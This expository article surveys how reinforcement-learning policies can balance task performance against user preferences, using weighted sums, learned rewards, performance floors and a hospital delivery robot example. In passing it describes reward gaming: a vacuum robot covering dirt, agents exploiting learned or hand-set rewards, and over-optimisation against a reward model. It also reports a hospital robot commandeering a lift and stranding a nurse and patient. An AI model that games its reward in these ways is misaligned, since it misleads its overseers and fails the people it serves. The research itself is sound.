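# Policies that satisfy user preferences and still perform well at their task

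## The two requirements and a worked example

In the study of sequential decisions, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Warehouse robots use policies to choose their next move, and dam software uses them to decide when to open and close the gates. Whoever deploys such a system wants its policy to do the job well and to respect the user's preferences, whether these are about the job itself or about other things. These two requirements can conflict, and users rarely state all their preferences. Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error.

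### Policies and returns

The Markov decision process is the standard description of a sequential decision problem. It consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward (a number the system receives at each step), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For a robot that carries medicines and samples round a hospital, the state might include its position, its load and the time of day. Its actions are to drive on, turn, wait or call a lift. The transition probabilities account for the chance that the lift is full, and the reward might be 1 for every delivery that arrives on time.

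A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

return = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a delivery rewarded ten steps later than another counts 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times as much. Return is the usual measure of task performance, though a simpler measure, such as the share of successful deliveries, often works as well. A policy is competent if it scores well enough on the chosen measure.

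A single return ranks all policies from best to worst, but several objectives don't by themselves give such a ranking. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each objective, so a policy's value is also a list. One policy may then score higher on punctuality and another on quietness. The decision process doesn't determine which is better, so the user has to provide the missing information.

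### What users want of a policy

Some preferences limit how the system does the task. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of breakfast tasks in a simulated home and defines preferences as constraints that bear on the task but do not appear in the stated goal. Its 16 simulated users hold about 14 preferences each, of which five or six apply to a typical task. Examples include using no dairy milk, putting cereal in the bowl before the milk, and making coffee with the espresso machine if there is one and by pour-over otherwise. For each preference, a short program checks whether a run satisfied it, violated it or did not involve it. A hospital might likewise forbid its robot to enter an isolation ward.

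Other preferences are matters of degree, and researchers usually model them as weights over objectives. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) steer a mobile robot with weights between 0 and 1 on objectives such as efficiency, speed and distance to people. The reward at each step is the weighted sum. When a shopper asks the robot to keep clear of her path, the weight on distance goes up and the robot takes a wider curve to its goal. The weights can also change with the room, the lighting and the presence of people. Sethuraman and colleagues treat reaching the goal and avoiding collisions as requirements that hold whatever the user says.

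Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, go further and describe the user only by a hidden list of weights. A traveller might put 3 on scenery, 2 on traffic and 1 on road surface. Her utility for a policy is the single score she implicitly gives it, calculated by multiplying the policy's expected total on each objective by that objective's weight and adding the results. If people could state their weights, it would be easy to use the weighted sum as the reward and solve for the best policy. People usually can't, so the weights have to be learned by asking them questions.

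One recent study suggests that a weighted sum can represent real people's preferences well. In the user study of *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), about 40 pairwise comparisons were enough to learn an accurate weighted-sum utility, and none of the alternatives based on language models predicted held-out answers better. The comparisons were between outcomes of allocation, not single decisions about who gets which heart. An allocation policy optimised for the learned utility reached 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both scores are measured by that same utility, so they are evidence about the optimisation, not about whether people had their values right.

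Other preferences concern the policy as a whole and can't be judged from any single step. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* that among policies with similar performance, some are more intuitive or easier for a person to intervene in. Their example is the decision tree, a policy made of branching tests in which every branch ends in an action. A hospital's safety officer might want a tree with at most fifteen nodes so that it can be checked by hand. Milani and colleagues point out that no set of local limits is equivalent to this limit on the total. Whether one branch can have another test depends on how many tests the other branches already have.

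Consistency is another property of this sort. Shao and colleagues imagine one policy that randomly produces either a good route or a bad one, and another that always produces a mediocre route. A user who sees a single route from each learns almost nothing about which policy she would prefer. Randomness itself can also matter. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a treatment policy that chooses medicines at random.

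Some preferences over whole policies cannot be expressed as a step-by-step reward. Suppose that the robot always passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each, and its user wants it to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right are then acceptable, but left-right and right-left are not. If the reward depends only on the junction and the turn, a left turn at the second junction must earn a higher reward than a right turn there for left-left to beat left-right, but a lower one for right-right to beat right-left. These conditions contradict each other, so no such reward can express the user's preference.

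Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and show that for each form, some tasks in some environments have no matching reward. Their example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The difficulty also arises when tasks are chosen at random. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew sets of acceptable policies 200 at a time, and under nearly every condition some of the sets had no matching reward. A hospital is a much larger environment, and how often the difficulty would arise there is unknown.

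Letting the state record the earlier turn fixes the junction case. Abel and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds a case in which the user wants randomness. No step-by-step reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A designer who plans to write the user's wishes into the reward should therefore first check that those wishes are about individual steps.

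### Why neither requirement is enough

A policy can do its job well in a way that the people around it reject. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, describes a nurse who was moving a patient from recovery when a robot overrode the lift. She and the patient ended up in the basement and had to wait until the robot had finished. Nothing had gone wrong with the robot's own errand. Other studies in the review mention noise and bulk. Such complaints matter more on a ward than they might elsewhere, because constant interruptions already put nurses under stress and lower the quality of their work, according to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023). Field evidence is thin, however. Ohneberg and colleagues found only 16% of the nursing robots they catalogued in practical use, with most of the rest still in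 tests or development.

Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes the opposite failure in Moxi, a delivery robot with LED eyes meant to make it look friendly. Nurses at two hospitals in Washington state said that it got lost in the corridors and struggled with lifts. They did not trust it with blood samples, which might have reached the laboratory too late to be usable. Some staff dressed it in a wig, and one nurse said that they used it most often to send sweets to other floors. One hospital dropped the robot in July 2024 and the other in August 2025. The report shows that a pleasant manner is worth little when deliveries fail, but it does not condemn the robot in general, because these are the accounts of a few nurses and Moxi's maker counts over 1.3 million completed tasks elsewhere.

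In the extreme case, the robot never leaves its charging dock, so it disturbs no patients and delivers nothing. Shao and colleagues include a "do nothing" policy in their model and give it zero on every objective, so that it can never beat a policy that achieves something. But if the designer measures a preference by disturbances avoided, the idle robot gets a perfect score on it. Agents built on language models also have a gap between finishing a task and satisfying the user, which belongs with the discussion of how much satisfying preferences reduces task performance.

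### A hospital delivery robot

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose engineers have five policies for the hospital robot, each with two invented scores. The task score is the share of deliveries that arrive on time, and the preference score is the share of the robot's travel that is away from patients' rooms. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Policy | Task score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
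| A | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A is never late but spends nine tenths of its travel near patients' rooms. D never goes near those rooms but is late with most of its deliveries.

E is a poor choice for anyone who cares about these two scores, because B and C both dominate it. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. E scores 0.60 and 0.50, while B scores 0.95 and 0.60, and C scores 0.70 on both. A does not dominate E because its preference score is lower than E's, and D does not because its task score is lower.

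None of the other four policies dominates another. From A to D in the table, the task score falls and the preference score rises at every step, so between any two of these policies, one has the better task score and the other has the better preference score. These four form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no available policy dominates.

The engineers can discard E before they know anything about the user's weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the general reason: if a user's utility rises with each score, a dominated policy can never have higher utility than the policy that dominates it. If utility is a weighted sum, with weight w on the task and 1 − w on the preference, B beats E by 0.35w + 0.10(1 − w), which is at least 0.10.

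This verdict holds only for the scores in the table, and adding another property the user cares about could change it. Suppose the five policies are decision trees, E's tree is the smallest, and the user cares about small trees. If we add tree size as a third column, neither B nor C dominates E, and E returns to the front. Milani and colleagues account for such whole-policy properties by describing each tree with a short list of features, including its reward, depth and number of leaves.

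To choose among A, B, C and D one needs to know the user's preferences. Finding them out by asking is called elicitation, and it usually relies on comparisons of two options, which people find easier than numerical scores. Their answers are not perfectly reliable. The usual way to describe the slips is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the user's hidden utilities for two policies, then

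P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

where β says how closely the answers follow the utilities. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the better policy wins almost every time. Take a user who weights the two scores equally. B is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775 to her, and C is worth 0.70. With β = 10 she prefers B to C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)), or about 0.68. Roughly one time in three, then, she names the policy that suits her less.

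In Shao and colleagues' model, the user instead answers "indistinguishable" whenever the utilities differ by no more than a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, she would decline to choose between B and C. In both models, her answers help least when two policies are nearly tied. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the errors are random around the true utilities. If a user consistently misreads what a policy will do, asking her again does not solve the problem.

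Researchers take four approaches to meeting both requirements. Some combine performance and preferences into a single score and optimise it. Others set a minimum performance that every candidate policy must reach before preferences count. A third group prepares a set of policies in advance, with a good one for every user they expect. A fourth alternates between asking the user questions and making new policies, as in the PASTEL algorithm of Milani and colleagues. These groups disagree about how much performance is lost by respecting preferences, whether candidates must be competent before anyone asks the user, and whether users can judge the policies they are offered.

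## Putting performance and preferences into one score

The most direct way to meet both requirements is to treat task performance as one of the user's preferences and maximise a single score.

The best argument for putting performance and preferences into one score is that users can then decide how to trade them off. How many late deliveries to accept for a quiet corridor is a question of values, and a hospice would answer it differently from an emergency department. An engineer who settles it in advance for both replaces their judgement with his own. If performance is part of the utility, the hospice can give it a small weight and the emergency department a large one.

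A theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947 supports using one score. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) restates it for sequential decisions, using lotteries whose prizes are complete runs of the system. The user must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her ranking must be transitive. Mixing the same third lottery into two others must never change which of them she prefers. Finally, whenever she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of the outer two must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. A reward whose expected total ranks the lotteries as she does exists if and only if her preferences meet all these conditions. The reward may depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, so the theorem doesn't contradict what Abel and colleagues proved about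 step-by-step rewards.

### Weighted sums

When the designer already knows the objectives, the usual score is a weighted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in a Markov decision process. For the hospital robot, let P be the task score, U the preference score and w the weight on the preference:

score = (1 − w)P + wU

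| Policy | Score | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 − 0.90w | w is below 0.091 |
| B | 0.95 − 0.35w | w is between 0.091 and 0.579 |
| C | 0.70 | never |
| D | 0.40 + 0.60w | w is above 0.579 |

A user with w = 0.6 cares somewhat more about quiet than about punctuality. D scores 0.76 and B scores 0.74, so she gets D, which is late on 60% of its deliveries. D is what she asked for if she meant that she would give up to 1.5 points of task score for each point of preference score, since moving from B to D gives up only about 1.4. But few people who say that quiet matters a little more than punctuality have an exchange rate in mind, and raising w from 0.57 to 0.59 is enough to cut the robot's on-time deliveries from 95% to 40%.

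C's failure to win at any weight is a different problem. No single policy dominates C, and a cautious hospital might well choose it. A user who judges each policy by the lower of its two scores would rank C first at 0.70, followed by B at 0.60, D at 0.40 and A at 0.10. But a weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of a graph of the two scores, and C lies inside that edge. It is below the straight line from B to D, which has a task score of about 0.81 at C's preference score of 0.70.

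*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same limitation in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Weighted sums, tried at 11 settings, missed solutions in the concave part of the Pareto front. An algorithm that keeps a set of undominated solutions while it learns missed only one solution.

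Defenders of weighted sums reply that the dent disappears if policies can randomise. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scores achievable in a discounted decision process then form a convex set, which has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal point is optimal for some weights. The hospital could run B on three days out of four and D on the fourth, which would average 0.81 on the task and 0.70 on the preference, beating C. If the system has to be deterministic, however, weighted sums can still miss Pareto-optimal policies, as *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates with an example in which the agent makes a single choice.

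Even with randomisation, the reply has two weaknesses. The mixture is optimal only at the exact weight where B and D tie, but every other mixture of the two is also optimal at that weight, so the weight doesn't determine which one the optimiser chooses. The average also hides what happens each day. For the user who judges each day by its lower score, the mixture averages 0.55, against 0.70 for C. A score that takes the minimum would serve her better, but it is harder to optimise. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a situation as the reward now plus the value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a non-linear score breaks the additivity this equation needs.

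### Learning the score from comparisons

Often nobody can write down the objectives, let alone the weights. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of the difficulty. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. In cancer treatment, the designer wants to avoid a patient's death above all else, but the usual algorithms don't work with an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.

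The alternative is to learn the reward from people's choices. Christiano and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short segments of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every step, and each segment's total is the sum of its rewards. The model then predicts the person's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the two totals as the utilities and β = 1, as *B-Pref* (2021) sets out.

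Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made, and the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the network's confidence in it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward. The 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

In 2026, developers of language models still learn rewards from comparisons, but many prefer an automatic check where one exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making the task checkable by a program if at all possible and reserving learned rewards for goals such as open-ended helpfulness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in Mellum 2's training data allowed such a check, so its developers did not need a reward model, whose noise could dominate training. *Rufus-Air* (2026),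 an open training recipe, includes a stage that uses a learned reward, but its developers took a public reward model and collected no new human judgements. The paper cautions that a higher score from that model does not always mean a better answer.

Newer methods also use comparisons to produce written criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model drafts several lists of criteria for each pair of outputs that a person has compared. A verifier keeps the lists that support the person's choice, and a judge uses the resulting criteria to assign rewards. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the criteria and the judge on comparisons. The judge in *C2* (2026) can also reject criteria that look untrustworthy. A user can read a list of criteria and object to it, which she can't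 do with a neural network.

### An agent trained on task, effort and preferences together

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the PPP study (for productivity, proactivity and personalization), directly tests the single score on language-model agents. A language model first rewrites precise requests as vague ones, cutting the average request for software tasks from 194 words to 11. The agent can then ask questions of a simulated user, played by another language model that has the full request.

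Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences about these questions. The agent trained on 12 of them, including short questions only, multiple choice only and no questions at all. The other eight appeared only in testing and include questions in Italian, questions with a joke and questions formatted as JSON, a data format.

The score for a run is the sum of three rewards. The first is for completing the task. The second depends on how much effort the agent's questions require from the user. It adds 0.05 if the original request contains the answers to all of them, and subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one the user would have to investigate. The third adds 0.05 for full compliance with the user's preference and subtracts a penalty for each violation.

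Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on this sum and on versions of it with parts left out. In the main test (SWE-Func-Loc, 488 cases), the agents had to find which functions in a program needed changing to fix a reported bug. The task measure is F1, which penalises both missed functions and false alarms.

| Rewards used in training | Task (F1) | Low-effort sessions (%) | Preference followed (%) |
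|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task and preference | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Compared with task-only training, joint training lowered F1 by half a point, a negligible drop, and raised the preference score by almost 32 points. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, the jointly trained agent scored higher on the task than the task-only agent, 26.63 to 25.45. The two user-related rewards conflict with each other more visibly than either conflicts with the task. Without the effort reward, the agent followed preferences more often but asked more questions that were a burden to answer.

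The table also shows that training on the task alone made the model follow preferences less often than it originally did. The clearest case is the JSON preference, which none of the agents had trained on. Compliance with it fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30 in the run without the personalization reward. With that reward, average compliance on the eight unseen preferences rose, so the agent learned something more general than the twelve preferences it was trained on.

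The personalization figures need careful interpretation, though, because Sun and colleagues averaged them only over runs in which the agent asked at least one question. An agent gets no credit for correctly asking nothing of a user who wants no questions, and no penalty for asking nothing of a user who wants at least three. The models also asked questions at very different rates, so the averages cover different shares of their runs. GPT-5 followed preferences in only 12.96% of the counted runs on the software task, but that figure excludes the runs in which it asked nothing.

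In a user study, 33 participants with programming experience worked through 100 software tasks with each of three models and rated them. The jointly trained model scored 3.75 overall, the original model 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. Participants judged that the jointly trained model respected their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, more than either of the others. It resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original model and 85% for GPT-5. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, and the jointly trained model asked more high-effort questions than the other two, which suggests that the simulated users didn't accurately reflect what people find tiresome. The study did not include the model trained on the task alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the preference reward.

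### Choosing the weights

The PPP study supports putting preferences in the score, but it does not support the argument that the user should decide how much each part counts. Sun and colleagues set the bonuses and penalties themselves, by trial, to balance the agent's questioning and to prevent it from exploiting the reward. With neither bonuses nor penalties for effort, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. With both, it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. In their scheme, asking anything of a user who wants no questions subtracts 1 from the score, as much as solving the task can add. Asking a long-winded question of a user who wants short ones subtracts only 0.1, and a user who finds such questions intolerable cannot raise that penalty.

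Training can also distort the weights that a designer has chosen. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the agent attempt each task several times and then rates each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. *GDPO* (2026) shows that this can give the same ratings to different sums of rewards. Suppose that an agent makes two attempts, and each can earn one point for completing the task and one for satisfying the user. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one point, their ratings are −1 and +1. If the better attempt earns both points, the ratings are still −1 and +1, so the agent gets no stronger signal for satisfying both the task and the user than for satisfying one of them. Sun and colleagues also sum their rewards before applying GRPO, but they probably lose less information than in this example because they use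 eight attempts per task and penalties of several sizes.

*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when two rewards are summed without rescaling, the one with the larger spread dominates, and the other loses influence in proportion to the ratio of their standard deviations. Two rewards with equal weights may therefore have very unequal influence on training.

Some methods partly fix this. *GDPO* rates the attempts on each reward separately before adding the ratings up, which restores the lost distinction. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training, because with equal weights the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing. *FLOORA* (2026), which presents a language model for architectural design, adds a learned preference score to several automatic checks. It notes that rescaling the learned score to the same range as the checks has the side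 effect of changing how strongly preferences count.

A designer still has to find out what the user's weights are. The usual approach is to infer them from comparisons, as in the heart transplant study, and PASTEL also learns a utility that is linear in a policy's features. A performance floor doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose its level, and under suitable conditions some weight has the same effect as the floor.

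### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model only estimates what the user wants, and optimisation tends to favour policies that the model overrates. Suppose the hospital's reward model was not trained on routes like those of policy E and gives E a preference score of 1.00 when the true figure is 0.50. With equal weights, E now scores 0.80 and B scores 0.775, so the optimiser selects E even though B is better on both task performance and true preference. The more policies the optimiser can search, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates.

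Gao and colleagues measured the effect on language models in 2023. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the number of comparisons affects this. They measure optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the trained policy's choices move away from those of the policy it started from. In a simplified model, they prove that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

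√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons. The ceiling holds however one fits the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation cannot raise it, and more comparisons raise it very slowly. To double √(log M), one would have to go from 100 comparisons to 100 million.

Their experiments are consistent with this. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Much smaller models learned from these labels and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each test question. The highest true reward they reached followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes that these artificial labels lack.

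Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is a workable defence, but it keeps the policy close to where it started, and a user with unusual preferences may need a policy far from that starting point. Checking task performance with a program protects only that part of the score. The optimiser can still exploit errors in the learned part, and this can reduce real performance if the weights allow it.

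### Preferences without a best policy

A finite decision problem always has a policy with the highest expected reward. With preferences in general, it may have no optimal policy, even when the user can rank every pair of lotteries without contradicting herself. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup prove this with an example that can be pictured as a machine with a button and a lamp. At each of two steps, the machine presses the button or waits, and the lamp then shows green or red at random. The user wants as many presses as possible if it is certain that the machine waited first and the lamp then showed green. Otherwise she wants as few as possible. Before the machine starts, no plan can guarantee a green lamp, so the best plan is never to press. But once the machine has waited and the lamp has turned green, the best action is to press. An optimal policy must be best from every point the machine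 can reach, so this problem has no optimal policy.

This user's preferences lack a property that the 2023 paper calls consistency. Preferences are consistent if, whenever one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so after we mix the same third lottery into both. Complete and transitive preferences with this property always have an optimal policy that needs no randomness. Consistency is a weaker requirement than the conditions for an expected reward, so the result also covers some users whose preferences no such reward can represent. One of them ranks any policy with even a tiny chance of some unacceptable event below every policy with no such chance, as a hospital might if its robot could enter an isolation ward. Another puts punctuality first and considers quiet only to break ties. Both have a best policy, but no weighted sum reproduces all their preferences. When there are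 only a few policies to choose from, a large enough penalty on the event or a small enough weight on quiet may select the right one, though the designer still has to guess how large or small.

Circular preferences are harder to accommodate. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who prefers whichever of two robot behaviours is better on at least two of three features, which are position, speed and stability. Suppose behaviour A ranks first on position, second on speed and third on stability, while B ranks third, first and second, and C ranks second, third and first. The user then prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, so no score can rank the three in a way that matches these preferences.

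The 2026 paper calls a policy optimal if the user does not, on average, prefer any other policy to it. Under a standard condition on the environment, such a policy always exists, although it may have to randomise, for instance by using each gait a third of the time. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, as in an ordinary decision process. On 12 of 13 simulated movement tasks, the paper's approximate method for larger problems did better than an earlier method or had overlapping confidence intervals with it. Eleven of the 13 tasks used ordinary rewards recast as comparisons, so only two tested circular preferences. In the theory, preferences are comparisons between single steps, so they cannot include wishes about the whole policy, such as a limit on the size of a decision tree. The user must also accept a policy that acts at random, and Hayes and colleagues doubted that patients would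 accept this when the policy chooses their medicines.

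## Setting a performance floor before preferences count

With a preference weight of 0.6, the weighted sum produced a hospital robot that is late on 60% of its deliveries. The argument for a performance floor is that satisfying preferences should not make up for doing the task badly. A ward that wants a quiet robot should get one only if that robot can also do the job. The designer therefore sets a minimum task performance first, then uses the user's preferences to choose among the policies that reach it.

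A floor also limits the damage when the preference score is wrong. Any floor above 0.60 would have ruled out policy E, which the optimiser chose earlier because a reward model overrated its quietness.

### The constrained problem

The designer looks for the policy π that

maximises U(π), subject to P(π) ≥ αP*

Here U is the preference score, P is task performance, P* is the best task performance any policy can achieve, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, every candidate policy must reach at least 90% of P*. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, which has one reward function to maximise and others that restrict what the policy may do. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári suggests that using several objectives is usually the easiest way for people to specify the problems they want to solve.

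For the robot, P* is policy A's task score of 1.00, so the floor equals α. A floor of 0.90 leaves A and B, and B is chosen because its preference score is 0.60 and A's is 0.10. A floor of 0.65 also admits C, which is then chosen because it has the highest preference score, 0.70. A weighted sum doesn't select C at any weight, so users can express some wishes with a floor that they can't express with a weighted sum.

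With five policies, one can read the answer from the table. With millions, designers usually turn the constraint into a price μ, the Lagrange multiplier, and optimise

U(π) + μ(P(π) − αP*)

Training alternates between two steps. First the policy improves on this score at the current μ. Then μ increases if the policy missed the floor, which puts more weight on the task, or decreases (though never below zero) if the policy cleared it. Training adjusts the weight this way, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

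Suppose the floor is 0.65 and the multiplier μ starts at zero. Only the preference counts at first, so the optimiser picks D, which misses the floor by 0.25. μ then rises, and once it passes 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73, the optimiser switches to B. B clears the floor, so μ falls until the optimiser switches back to D. It keeps alternating between B and D and never picks C.

Oscillation is a practical problem too. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to multipliers that respond late and then overshoot, and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, likewise finds that multiplier methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. His algorithm for language models, MOPO, maximises one objective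 while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

### When a floor is equivalent to a weight

Switching between B and D could work better than C, if the hospital will let chance decide which policy runs each day. Let q be the share of days on which the robot runs B. Its average task score is 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q), which reaches 0.65 when q is about 0.45. With B on 45% of days and D on 55%, the average preference score is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 1.00 = 0.82, well above C's 0.70.

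This mixture corresponds to a weight of w = 1/(1 + μ), because dividing U + μP by 1 + μ gives the weighted sum of the previous section. A multiplier of 0.73 makes w about 0.58, the weight at which B and D tied. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves more generally that floors and weights select from the same Pareto front if the class of policies is broad enough.

The equivalence is limited because every mixture of B and D ties at that weight, and only the floor determines how to divide the days. The two methods are fully interchangeable only when the best policy at the floor is also the only best policy at some weight. With a floor of 0.95, the best policy is B, as it is for any weight between 0.091 and 0.579.

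If the hospital insists on one fixed policy, the 0.65 floor selects C, but no weight does. The multiplier method then estimates that 0.82 is achievable when the true figure is 0.70, and this difference of 0.12 is called a duality gap. A gap can also appear when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The gap is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A hospital that doesn't know how often its lifts will be full, and wants a guarantee for the worst case, could have the same problem.

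*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simple problem in which no fixed combination of the rewards can produce the best policy. The paper proposes treating the multiplier as part of the state and updating it while the system runs. The hospital's robot would then switch to B when its punctuality had fallen and to D when it had deliveries to spare, approaching the right proportions over time.

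A floor on the average also breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for using a single score, which is that mixing the same third lottery into two others never reverses the preference between them. With a floor of 0.65, the user prefers C to D because D's task score is below the floor. If we mix each of them half and half with A, the task scores become 0.85 and 0.70, so both mixtures pass. The user then prefers the mixture with D, because its preference score is 0.55 and the other's is 0.40. No expected reward can represent this reversal.

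Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, attribute two practical drawbacks to such violations. The best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise, and it may depend on the starting state. An ordinary decision process, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

A floor on average performance also allows bad individual runs. The mixture of B and D meets the 0.65 floor, yet most deliveries are late on the 55% of days when the robot runs D, and punctuality on other days doesn't help a patient whose sample is late. A single fixed policy can also have bad days that don't show in its expected return, which averages over luck with lifts and crowds. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the constraint to hold with probability one, and adds information to the state to achieve this. That may be too strict for deliveries, since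 no policy can guarantee punctuality on a day when every lift breaks down. A hospital could instead require the floor to hold on, say, 95% of days.

### Building varied candidates above the floor

Before any user is known, there is no preference score to maximise. The designer can instead keep the performance floor and maximise variety, so that later users can choose among different competent policies. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality (DOMiNO).

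DOMiNO compares policies by their occupancy measures d(s, a), which are how often each policy is in state s and takes action a. A policy's task performance is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Two policies with different occupancy measures behave differently on average, even if they perform equally well.

Real systems have too many states to compare one by one, so DOMiNO summarises each state and action by a short list of features, φ(s, a). For a simulated walker, these are the positions and velocities of its joints. The average of the features under policy i is ψᵢ. To push policy i away from the most similar other policy, j, the method adds a diversity reward at each step:

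diversity reward = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Suppose the hospital robot has two features, which record whether it is in the north or south corridor. Policy 1 spends 70% of its time in the north and 30% in the south, while policy 2 spends 40% and 60%. The difference ψ₁ − ψ₂ is (0.3, −0.3), so policy 1 gets a reward of 0.3 for each step in the north corridor and −0.3 for each step in the south. For policy 2 the signs are reversed. These rewards push each policy to spend more time in the corridor it already visits more than the other policy does.

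The formula is the gradient of the squared distance between the two averages, up to a constant, and it changes as the policies change. That change matters because Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no fixed step-by-step reward can express constrained problems in general.

The agent trains all its policies together. At the start of each episode it picks one at random, runs it, and updates running averages of that policy's task reward and features. It uses these averages to calculate the diversity reward and adjust the policy's own multiplier, which gives more weight to the task reward when the policy is below the floor and to diversity when it is above. The first policy receives only the task reward, and its performance is used as the estimate of the best achievable. If that policy trains badly, the floor for all the others will be too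 low.

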